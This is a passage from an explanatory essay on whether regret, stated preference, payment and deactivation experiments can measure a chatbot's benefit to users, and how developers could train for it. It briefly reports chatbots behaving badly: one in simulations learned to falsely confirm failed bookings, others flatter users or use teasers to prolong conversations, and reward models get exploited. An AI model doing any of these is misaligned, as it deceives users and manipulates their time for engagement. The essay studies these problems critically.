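One participant reported sometimes scrolling more after a blocker prompted them to stop, which the researchers interpret as reactance. If they are right, a restriction meant to reduce use can increase it, and a company that saw only the extra minutes could conclude that the person liked the app more. A break reminder in a chatbot could have the same effect on some users, although a single interview is very little evidence for this.

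### Regret about harmless use

People can also regret use that did them good. *Why we feel regret and guilt about using digital technology* (Schoetensack, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 150 people in six European countries about their free time. Participants brought up guilt and regret without being asked about either.

Some participants valued undemanding videos because they could relax with them after work, but regretted watching them because relaxing this way seemed passive and unproductive. They often compared it with reading a book. One woman said she really enjoyed TikTok in the evening, then mentioned "the talk about it being bad for one's mental health." Others worried about effects on their sleep that they had heard of but not noticed.

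Public criticism probably causes some of the regret that people report, though interviews cannot show how much. The critics may still be right. For example, a person might sleep badly for months and connect this with their phone only after reading that phones can disrupt sleep.

A change in a chatbot's reputation could be mistaken for a change in the product. If newspapers spend a year condemning AI companions, users may report more regret about the same conversations. Comparing regret about a companion app with regret about a coding assistant has a similar problem, because few people feel ashamed of getting help with code.

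A study by Eoin Whelan suggests that regret about social media may matter less in the long run than the poll about TikTok and X implies. According to a summary by the psychologist Chris Ferguson in Marginal Revolution's *Do teens regret their social media use?*, Whelan asked 389 people aged 20 to 24 to rate 20 possible regrets about their teenage years. Not sticking up for oneself ranked first, and spending too much time on social media ranked 13th. Regret about social media did not predict life satisfaction, but people who regretted not exercising or not working harder at school tended to be less satisfied with their lives.

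However, the ranking does not show how strong each regret is, and it may understate regret about social media. Guo and colleagues cite research by Gilovich and Medvec, who found that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. Four of the top five regrets in Whelan's study are failures to act, such as not learning practical skills. People could have regretted their time on social media every evening and still rank it low years later.

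This kind of regret was not linked to life satisfaction, which is a reason not to treat it as a measure of harm. The use may still have been harmful, since the people it harmed may not be the ones who regret it.

Mood and luck probably affect regret too. A student who talks to a chatbot until 2 a.m. may regret it if they fail an exam the next day and forget about it if they pass. Some people also give higher regret ratings than others, whatever they have been doing. In Ahmed and colleagues' data, stable differences between people accounted for about 20% of the variation in regret.

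### Harm that nobody regrets

Regret depends on what people would otherwise have been doing, so harmful use can cause very little of it. Ahmed and colleagues found that regret was about 0.3 points higher on the seven-point scale for sessions between midnight and 10 a.m., when many people would otherwise be asleep, even after accounting for session length. Regret also seemed higher after people had been using a work app, but that difference could be due to chance. They argue that people feel little regret about a session if it displaces nothing in particular.

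An evening with a companion chatbot may displace nothing a lonely person values. If they lose friends because of the habit, they have even less to regret, so their regret ratings and retention could both improve while they became more isolated.

People also cannot regret harm they don't know about. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. A real customer would regret nothing until they arrived at the hotel, so a survey at the end of the session or even the day would miss the problem. Someone whose chatbot wrongly takes their side in a quarrel might never find out that it was wrong.

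Regret is also a poor way to detect reactance. A user who tells off a pushy chatbot may be irritated and still sure they were right to do it, like the dissatisfied but confident students in Fitzsimons and Lehmann's granola bar experiment.

Asking people about regret is a better way to detect compulsion, but only if they are asked late enough. Someone who enjoys a conversation at midnight may not regret it until the next morning.

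### Comparisons that make regret useful

A single figure, such as 26.5% of sessions, mixes all these influences. Regret is more informative in a comparison that holds most of them constant.

Comparing the same person's intended and unintended sessions partly corrects for general guilt about screen time. That guilt applies to both kinds of session, so any difference in regret between them is more likely to reflect what happened in each. A chatbot developer could ask a small sample of users what they came for and how long they planned to stay, then ask about regret the next day. Recording the plan in advance prevents hindsight from changing it.

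But the times when people open an app without a purpose aren't random. Ahmed and colleagues' participants described turning to social media to escape a task or a bad feeling. They might have regretted that time however they had spent it, in which case the app is only partly responsible for the regret.

A company could deal with this problem by randomly assigning users to versions of the same chatbot with and without teasers, then asking both groups the same question about regret at the same time of day. Public criticism, bad moods and approaching exams should affect the two groups about equally.

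Such a test needs far more people than any of the social media studies had. If users regret 20% of sessions with teasers and 15% of sessions without them, a company that collects one rating from each user would need about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a small number for a company that already runs A/B tests on its users.

The company would also have to choose the right total. Imagine these results for a typical user in one week:

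| Version | Sessions | Regretted sessions | Share regretted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without teasers | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| With teasers | 20 | 3 | 15% |

Teasers add some sessions that the user regrets and many that the user doesn't mind, so the number of regretted sessions rises while their share falls. If regretted time is the concern, the company should count regretted sessions or minutes per person. It should also include people who have stopped using the app, since those who regretted it most may have left.

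Random assignment cannot remove an influence on regret that differs between the versions being compared. An affectionate chatbot might cause more regret than a formal one simply because people are embarrassed to admit they enjoy its company. A flattering chatbot could cause less regret than an honest one because its users may never discover that it was wrong.

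## What can measure benefit if choice cannot?

People don't regret harm they haven't noticed, so a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot helps its users needs a standard of benefit that doesn't depend on use or regret, and a way to measure it. Economists and philosophers have proposed several standards, which differ mainly in how much weight they give to people's own choices.

### Correcting choices or replacing them

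In the 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen argued that people can knowingly choose something that is not best for them. Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If the thought of someone being tortured makes you feel sick, you act from sympathy when you help to stop it, and you benefit too. If it doesn't affect your own well-being but you act because torture is wrong, you are acting from commitment, and your choice is weak evidence about your welfare. One woman whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed kept swearing to her AI companion that she loved it. If she did so out of duty, her messages were evidence of what she thought she owed the companion rather than of any benefit to her.

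Sen also observed that people who have gone without something for a long time often learn to want less. A lonely person may be very satisfied with an evening of chatting because they have stopped expecting company. Satisfaction ratings, like choices, can therefore be a poor measure of benefit.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wanted to measure experience directly. Kahneman distinguished decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, how good or bad it feels to live through. In the simplest version, people rate their feelings from moment to moment, and

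experienced utility = sum of (rating × time)

An experience that scores +2 per minute for thirty minutes and then −3 per minute for ten has a total of 60 − 30 = 30. People don't remember experiences by adding them up this way. Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water twice, once for a minute and once for a minute plus thirty seconds in which the water warmed slightly. Most people chose to repeat the longer trial, although it was more painful in total, apparently because it ended less badly. Similarly, a chatbot that ends a conversation charmingly could get a better rating than the rest of the conversation deserved.

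Frequent ratings would avoid this problem, but they would interrupt the conversation. And people care about more than how they feel. A student who spends a dull hour learning statistics from a chatbot may have low experienced utility and still have spent the hour well.

Another standard is informed preference, meaning what people would choose if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. Someone who subscribes to a companion app to cure their loneliness might not subscribe if they knew it wouldn't work. But nobody can observe this hypothetical choice.

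In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a rule that ranks options using the choices people actually make. The rule first discards any choice a person made while misunderstanding the options. Roughly, option x is then better for the person than option y if, in the remaining choices, they never choose y when x is available. If they choose x in some circumstances and y in others, the rule usually leaves the two unranked.

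Suppose a user tells a chatbot in the afternoon that they always want an ordinary goodbye. At midnight they say goodbye, the chatbot hints that it has one more thing to say, and they stay. The two choices conflict. If the chatbot had nothing more to say, the user stayed because of a false belief, so the rule discards the midnight choice and keeps the afternoon one. If it did have something interesting to say, the user made no mistake, and the rule doesn't resolve the conflict.

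Bernheim and Rangel do not assume the earlier, calmer choice is the right one. Some people would trust it because the user was not yet tempted, while others would say people can properly appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. The choices alone cannot settle which view is correct. Asking the user which choice should count does not help much, because the answer is another choice made at a particular moment.

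The rule therefore requires evidence of error, which can be simple. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. Nobody concludes that they want to be hit by a car. For drug addiction, Bernheim and Rangel cite neuroscientific evidence that repeated use disrupts how the brain predicts rewards in response to drug-related cues. They would therefore give more weight to choices made away from those cues, such as a commitment made in advance. Applying the same argument to chatbots would require evidence of a similar disruption, which a user's late-night visits do not provide.

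### The hidden rational self

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the whole project of correcting choices. They argue that it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists must then work out what the inner agent wants, but psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists.

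In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it wanted $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which price is the mistake.

Infante and colleagues also imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who is more likely to choose cream cake when a cafeteria displays it prominently. They then give Joe unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. They see no reason to assume that the cake's position would stop affecting his choice, because being drawn to a cake at the front of the counter is not an error of reasoning. A user might likewise enjoy an affectionate chatbot after a bad day and find it irritating at work, without being wrong either time.

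The objection is weaker when an outside fact settles the question. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than necessary for identical electricity are probably making a mistake. The user whose chatbot lied about a failed booking is in a similar position, since we can know they wanted a real booking without a theory of an inner self.

Bernheim and Rangel can answer this objection by saying that they never claim to find a person's true preferences. Their rule discards some choices and respects the rest, and it gives no ranking where the remaining choices conflict. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends correcting preferences more generally. It separates procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On this account, correcting someone's preferences means asking what would make them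 coherent, which does not require a perfect reasoner inside the person's head.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has a different defense. As Infante and colleagues explain, he denies that well-being consists of getting what one prefers, even when the preference is informed and rational. He thinks preferences are useful because they are often good evidence of what benefits people. In a later exchange, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticize. His view suits developers because it allows a choice between coding assistants to be good evidence of benefit even if a user's reply to a pleading companion chatbot is not.

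Critics also worry that correcting people's choices is paternalistic, a polite way of overruling them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who favor gently steering people towards better choices, say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves." Infante and colleagues reply that this standard makes the planner seem less like a child's guardian only if the judgment is really the person's own, rather than one the planner has reconstructed.

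Measuring benefit does not commit anyone to interfering with people's choices. Hausman supports corrected preferences as a measure of welfare but has serious reservations about using them to steer people. Sunstein and Thaler add that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and a chatbot has to respond to a goodbye somehow. A company that trains its chatbot on whether users keep replying has not left the decision to them, because the training changes what they choose.

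Sugden proposes that we stop asking what would maximize people's welfare and look instead for arrangements they could each agree to, an approach Collins calls contractarian in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*. For a chatbot, this might mean letting users decide how it handles goodbyes, and making it easy to change the setting or leave. That would respect people's choices, but it would not show whether the chatbot made anyone less lonely.

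### What people would pay to keep or remove a product

Economists often measure the value of a free product by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up. Unlike a message count, this measure puts everything the user values about the product on one scale, including practical help that a questionnaire about emotions would miss.

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) made such questions realistic by asking more than 1,000 American college students for the smallest payment they would accept to stop using TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students knew that the researchers might later draw a random offer, which they would receive only if their answers implied they would accept it. Someone who needs $50 has no reason to say $80, because they could miss a $60 offer they would have liked, or to say $20, because they might then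 have to stop for $30.

Users wanted an average of $55 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. By the usual economic standard, which assumes other people's use stays the same, both apps greatly benefit their users. To drop that assumption, Bursztyn and colleagues also asked students how they would value a shutdown for all participating students on their campus, including themselves.

| What would happen for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
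|---|---|---|
| Only the student stops | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student stops while researchers also ask others to stop | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participating students stop | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average user would demand money to leave alone and pay money for everyone to leave together. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others do, even though they would prefer it not to exist. The amounts for TikTok show how this can happen:

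using it with others − going without it alone = $55

using it with others − nobody using it = −$24

going without it alone − nobody using it = −$24 − $55 = −$79

Using TikTok is worth $55 to average users compared with being left out, which is itself a loss they value at about $79. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked why students kept using apps they wanted to shut down, the most common answer was fear of missing out, the main reason for 40% of the TikTok users and 76% of the Instagram users.

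The $79 is a rough figure because it combines money that people would demand with money that they would pay, and the mug experiment shows that these can differ a lot. The shutdown was also uncertain. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the research, reports that the shutdown would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. Students put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram.

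The proportion of users in the trap also depends on how the question is asked. In the money measure, 60% of TikTok users placed a negative value on the app's existence, but only 33% said directly that they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. Still, the method alone does not seem to explain the results. Students gave navigation apps a positive value even when the whole campus would lose them, and only 5% of those surveyed preferred a world without them.

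Companion chatbots are less likely to create this kind of trap, because a user who leaves does not miss conversations among friends. Assistants for work and study are more likely to create one. A student might dislike using AI for essays but fear falling behind classmates who use it. Such a student would want to be paid to stop if the others continued, but might pay to have the whole class stop.

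A companion chatbot can create a similar gap in a different way. Someone who has told a chatbot about their life for a year might demand $200 to lose it and still wish they had never started. The $200 measures how much it would hurt to leave now, including any dependence the chatbot has created. A company could raise this figure by making its chatbot more helpful or by making it more painful to leave.

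### What happens when people stop using social media

In a deactivation experiment, researchers remove a product from a random group and compare how that group fares with how everyone else does. This avoids asking people to predict life without the product.

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Allcott and three other economists paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, in an experiment published in 2020 as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. Those who left spent more time offline, including with friends and family, and knew less about the news. Their self-reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. Yet the median user had wanted about $100 to leave for the month. Facebook was therefore valuable when measured by the payment people wanted, even though they reported being slightly better off without it.

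In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger version before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid a random 27% of participants $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and paid the rest $25 to do so for one week. Because the comparison group also took a short break, everyone knew they were in a deactivation study, which should reduce the influence of that knowledge on their answers.

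Afterward, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the past four weeks. Leaving Facebook for the longer period improved an index of these feelings by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The estimate for Instagram was 0.041, but it did not meet the researchers' own threshold for statistical significance after they adjusted for the many outcomes they tested.

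Phone records showed that people who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it that way. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with other apps, not with time with friends. If a user replaces one companion chatbot with another, a deactivation experiment will similarly measure only the difference between the two.

The experiment also shows why random assignment is worth the effort. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to the same data, their results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions.

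### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this design to AI assistants in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 American adults who had used ChatGPT at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. They randomly assigned 306 to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day.

A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of common AI services. It also checked each participant's ChatGPT account for new conversations, including those on a phone. Participants completed five surveys by the end of the intervention and short daily questionnaires about their mood, work and social life.

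Of these people, 84.4% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, stopping for two weeks affected their social lives. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group.

| Outcome | Effect of the longer break |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
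| Feeling of social support | +0.10 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Daily working time | −0.05 (could be chance) |
| Emotional state | No detectable effect |
| Broader psychological well-being | No detectable effect |

The daily questionnaires showed similar results. People in the 14-day group interacted with more people each day, and the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. The groups did not differ detectably in the average time they spent socializing, but the gap in time also widened.

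Some participants said they asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. In 7.7% of the written answers from the 14-day group, people explicitly described turning to others for something they would otherwise have sought from AI. About 42% reported better social interactions, and about the same share reported little or no change.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI assistants can displace human contact even when nobody uses them as friends. Someone who asks an assistant about dinner, for example, might otherwise have called their mother. They found that social contact and satisfaction after one week statistically accounted for part of the later fall in loneliness. But they randomly assigned the break, not the contact, so this part of the explanation rests on correlation.

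Two weeks after the break ended, 442 participants answered a follow-up survey. The 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, and also reported feeling more competent and autonomous. They said they were using AI less than the other group, but among the 326 who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ detectably in messages, sessions or time. A company looking only at its usage data would not have seen that the break had helped anyone.

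The effect on loneliness is small and imprecise. The published p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.19 to −0.01 standard deviations. The researchers chose their sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3, three times the one they found. The finding on emotional state is also uncertain, because a study of this size could easily miss an effect as small as the one for Facebook.

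By the end of the intervention, 74.3% of the one-day group were still answering, compared with 85.9% of the 14-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were doing unusually well, the longer break would look better than it was. The researchers tried to correct for dropout and got similar estimates, but no correction can fully account for people who did not answer. Only 81% of those who finished in the 14-day group complied fully, which would tend to make the measured effect smaller.

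The sample also excludes anyone who would not stop using ChatGPT for $40 a week. People who depend on it for work or because of a disability may have refused, as may people who found the idea of a break distressing. The average effect for all users could be better or worse than the experiment found.

Finally, losing a tool differs from never having had it. These participants had built routines around ChatGPT, so they lost its convenience as well as its effect on their social lives. Some of the benefit may have come from the novelty of a changed routine. Some of the harm may also have been missed, because working time doesn't measure how much people got done. None of these measures would detect a drop from five reports a week to three in the same working hours.

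### Trials and surveys of chatbot use

Researchers can also assign people to use a chatbot instead of taking one away. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint study by MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

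Loneliness fell slightly over the month, but so did socializing with other people. Neither change can be attributed to the chatbot, because everyone in the trial used one. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season might explain both.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, less social and more dependent on it. The analysis accounted for how lonely they were at the start, but they chose the extra time themselves, so a bad week could have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot.

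With time spent held constant, people who used the neutral or the expressive voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. But voice also led people to talk for longer, with averages of 5.6 minutes a day for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the expressive one, compared with 4.4 for text. If longer conversations make people lonelier, holding time constant hides part of the harm that voice causes, so the fairest comparison would not adjust for time.

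The trial also provides little evidence about heavy use, since the average participant talked for only about five minutes a day. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined the same trial with a survey of more than 4,000 users and an automated analysis of over 3 million conversations. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges, so an average over all users could hide harm to this group.

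Surveys can reach people who already have close relationships with chatbots. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Nature Human Behaviour published the study in August 2026.

People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. So did people who described their chatbot as something like a friend or partner, and those whose chats contained more companionship. The link between using chatbots mainly for companionship and lower well-being was stronger among people who used chatbots more intensively or told them more about themselves.

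Yet intensive use in general went with higher well-being in the survey, the opposite of what Fang and colleagues found for daily minutes. The measures differ, because Zhang and colleagues' questions about intensity also covered how proud people were of using chatbots and how much a part of their routine it was. In the smaller group who shared their chats, intensity had no detectable link with well-being. Neither correlation gives a developer much reason to treat longer use as good or bad in itself.

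People with fewer close friends and relatives were also more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. They may have been unhappy before they started using chatbots. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests a cause that a single survey cannot establish.

Following people over time helps a little. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for company, and such use predicted later loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) likewise links sustained AI companionship with lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Knowing which came first rules out some explanations, but a third factor, such as a divorce, could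 still increase both chatbot use and loneliness.

Experiments give a more favorable picture of AI companions, at least in the short term. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews research in which talking to a companion reduced loneliness, both after a single conversation and over a week. Talking to one helped more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a task-focused assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the relief.

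A human may still do better over time. In another study in the review, daily texting with a randomly assigned peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a companion. However, the human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage. In a six-week study, college students with access to a companion designed for wellness improved more than students without it. That result may not apply to a companion designed to keep people talking.

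These findings are compatible with the worrying correlations. A conversation can relieve loneliness tonight and also make someone less likely to call a friend tomorrow. Or companions may help, and lonelier people may use them more, as sick people use more medicine. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial had no group without a chatbot, so its results could not show which explanation is right.

The table separates what each of the main chatbot studies randomized from what it could only observe.

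| Study | Randomized | Only observed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Fourteen days or one day without AI | Whether more social contact reduced loneliness |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and topic | Whether longer daily use increased loneliness |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | Whether companionship use lowered well-being |

### When the standards disagree

Suppose a woman talks to a companion chatbot every evening. She enjoys it and would want $60 to give it up for four weeks. She then joins an experiment that pays her that much to stop, and by the end of the four weeks she is less lonely than before.

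Her visits and her price both suggest that the chatbot benefits her. A developer who takes reduced loneliness as the standard would conclude the opposite. Experienced utility could support either view, depending on how long the experiment lasts. Imagine that she rates her evenings out of 10, as follows:

| Week | Evenings with the chatbot | Evenings without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
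| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 |

She misses the chatbot at first, then starts seeing friends. Over four weeks, her evenings would total 196 points with the chatbot and 175 without it. If her evenings without it stayed at 8 points each for another four weeks, the eight-week totals would be 392 with the chatbot and 399 without it. The result of an experiment would therefore depend on its length. Real experiments may have the same problem, since the social effects in Zhao and colleagues' two-week study were still growing when it ended.

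Bernheim and Rangel would ask why she wanted $60. If she expected to be lonelier without the chatbot, she was mistaken about what she was choosing, and the company should ask her again now that she knows otherwise. If her price drops to $10, much of the $60 came from a false prediction.

But she might still want $60. Perhaps she and the chatbot are writing a long story together, and she would accept a little loneliness to finish it. Her informed preference would then be to go back, and Infante and colleagues would see no reason to call this a mistake. She may reasonably care more about another part of her life than about loneliness.

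More data on her feelings would not settle how much loneliness the story is worth. The company could tell her what changed during the break and let her decide how often to use the chatbot. If she chose two evenings a week, that would be better evidence of what she wants than the seven evenings in the old log, and a chatbot that talked her into a third would be working against her choice.

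## How could a model be trained and tested for benefit?

A company can ask a user how many evenings a week she wants to spend with a chatbot, but it can't ask her about every response. Developers need a score for each response to train a model, and a comparison between versions to decide whether to launch one. They could base both on better evidence than replies and return visits, though they would need to combine several measurements.

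### What each measurement can distinguish

The table shows what a developer should expect under each of the four motives. "Measured" means researchers have observed the pattern among users of chatbots or social media. "Inferred" means it follows from theory, laboratory experiments or what people say they would do.

| Motive | Immediate replies | Later return | Liking over time | Later regret | Effect of removal |
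|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance | A few more (measured) | Less (inferred) | Falls (inferred) | Low (inferred) | Relief (inferred) |
| Curiosity | More (measured) | Little change (inferred) | Depends on the answers (inferred) | Depends on the answers (inferred) | Small (inferred) |
| Compulsion | More (inferred) | More (inferred) | Steady or falling (inferred) | High (measured) | Better off, after a hard start (inferred) |
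| Benefit | More or fewer (inferred) | Usually more (inferred) | Steady (inferred) | Low (measured) | Worse off (inferred) |

Only four of the twenty entries are based on measurements, and even those are approximate. The two for immediate replies come from the farewell experiments, in which some people answered Jessie angrily and others asked what the "one more thing" was. The two for regret come from small studies of social media, in which people regretted unplanned use the most and getting things done the least, though unplanned use is not always compulsive.

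No single column in the table separates all four motives. Any of them can produce more replies. Return visits should distinguish reactance from compulsion, but not compulsion from benefit, because people also return to a chatbot that helps them. Someone who uses a chatbot compulsively can still like it a lot. Later regret should distinguish compulsion from benefit, but not reactance from benefit.

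Removing access to the chatbot comes closest to testing for benefit, because only people who were benefiting should end up worse off without it. But if people improve after losing access, the result doesn't show whether the chatbot had been annoying them or keeping them up at night.

Two or three columns together are more informative than one. Frequent visits suggest benefit when users have little regret and are worse off after losing access, but compulsion when they have a lot of regret and are better off after losing it.

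### From survey answers to a reward

A developer could turn these measurements into a procedure with five steps:

1. Randomly assign users to clean endings or hooks. With a clean ending, the chatbot answers the question or returns the goodbye and then stops. The clean version should include any information that the hook would hold back, or the test will partly compare informative answers with uninformative ones.
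2. At the start of a random sample of sessions, ask what the user wants to do and how long they plan to stay. Compare this with what happened.
3. Three days later, ask about a random sample of sessions. Did the user get what they came for, did the answer hold up, and do they wish the session had not happened?
4. Train a model to predict these later answers, and use its predictions as a reward.
5. Keep a random group on the clean version for six months or more, and compare its sleep, loneliness or whatever else the company has chosen as its standard of benefit with everyone else's. Never train on this group's answers, so that they remain a fair test.

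Asking people about their purpose could itself change how they behave. Hsee and Ruan's participants looked at fewer unpleasant pictures when they first had to predict how they would feel. The company should therefore ask the question equally often in both groups and omit it from some sessions in each.

For the fourth step, a reward model like Chai's needs only a new label, which is 1 if the user later said the conversation had helped. However, a survey gives one answer about a whole conversation, and training requires knowing which responses helped.

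Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest training a model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. In the simplest version, each response earns

credit = prediction after the response − prediction before it

Suppose the predicted chance that the user will call the conversation helpful starts at 50%. It rises to 65% after a clear explanation and 75% after a good example, then falls to 72% after a teaser. The three responses score 15, 10 and −3 points. The total, 22 points, is the last prediction minus the first, so prolonging the conversation raises the total only if the extra messages make it more helpful. Anderson and colleagues point out that this technique solves the problem of assigning credit, but someone still has to decide which outcome to predict.

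The predictions will sometimes be wrong, and training will tend to exploit the errors, as happened with version 12 of Meta's AI characters. After each round of training, the company should survey users of the new version. If the predicted scores have risen but users' actual answers have not improved, the company should stop training.

### A launch decision with invented numbers

Suppose a company gives 100,000 users an assistant with clean endings and another 100,000 the same assistant with hooks. It also collects later answers about 2,000 randomly chosen sessions from each version. The weekly figures are averages over everyone assigned to each version, including people who stopped using it.

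| Measure | Clean endings | Hooks |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per user per week | 40 | 46 |
| Day-30 retention | 30% | 31% |
| Sessions per user per week | 10 | 10.5 |
| User got what they came for | 70% | 66% |
| User wishes the session had not happened | 10% | 14% |

All three engagement signals favor the hooks. With 100,000 users in each group, even the one-point gain in retention is too large to be luck. The survey results favor clean endings. Success and regret each differ by 4 points between the groups, and the margins of error on those differences are about 3 and 2 points respectively, so both differences are probably real.

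Because the number of sessions differs, the company should also compare totals per user:

successful sessions per week: 10 × 0.70 = 7.0 with clean endings, 10.5 × 0.66 ≈ 6.9 with hooks

regretted sessions per week: 10 × 0.10 = 1.0 with clean endings, 10.5 × 0.14 ≈ 1.5 with hooks

The hooks add six messages a week and about one regretted session every two weeks, with no detectable gain in successful sessions. The company should launch the clean version. The weekly totals already include the extra people the hooks retained, so that retention is not a separate reason to keep the hooks.

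The decision would have been harder if the hooks had raised the number of sessions to 12. Users would then have had about 7.9 successful sessions and 1.7 regretted ones. More data could not determine how many successes make up for one regret, so the company would have to choose a number, preferably before it saw the results.

### Ranking tweets by what people say they want

Social media offers some evidence of what happens when a system follows what people say they want instead of how they behave. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then said whether they wanted more tweets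 like each one.

Users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. The algorithm also selected tweets that were 0.47 standard deviations angrier, and these tweets left readers feeling angrier.

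Milli and colleagues then used the answers to simulate a feed. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes," 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no," and kept the ten highest-scoring of each user's roughly twenty tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but the improvement came mostly from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in the simulated feed as in the algorithm's.

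People's stated preferences can therefore also be biased. A chatbot trained on similar answers might learn to agree with its users' politics. In a further simulation, the researchers broke ties between tweets by ranking those less hostile to the other political side higher. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side, so a developer may be able to correct a known bias without discarding the ratings.

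The study has limits as a precedent. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would have come back to it or been better off. The pool of tweets was small, and the algorithm had picked about half of it. Participants also answered a question about what they wanted to see, which is different from what benefits them.

Platforms can collect stated preferences through user surveys and controls such as a "Do not recommend" button. But Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe these preferences, so engagement remains the main basis for ranking.

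### Does the timing of returns reveal benefit?

*System-2 Recommenders* infers utility from the timing of visits, and its method depends on the effect of impulse fading faster than the effect of utility. In most of the simulations, the effect of impulse faded four times as fast. If the unit of time is a day, the effect of impulse halves about every 4 hours and the effect of utility about every 17 hours.

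When both effects faded at the same rate, the method made large errors in estimating what the simulated user found useful. So it can't distinguish real help from a compulsion that lasts just as long, and training on its estimates could strengthen the compulsion.

The inference therefore fails when a compulsion lasts. Agarwal and colleagues accept that people may keep returning to a platform that does not serve their long-term goals. They still expect the method to be a better guide than ordinary engagement signals across many users, because other research has found that utility and long-term retention tend to go together. That is plausible for products where compulsion is rare. Before relying on the method, the maker of a companion app should check whether users with high estimated utility report little regret and are worse off when they lose access.

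The method's proof assumes that what the system shows people does not depend on when they visited before, so a companion that remarks on a user's long absence breaks this assumption. The method may also need a great deal of data. One experiment used about a million simulated sessions from a single user, and a real person who opened an app ten times a day would take 280 years to produce as many. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar users, which would help only if those users return for similar reasons.

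### New ways to learn from chatbot users

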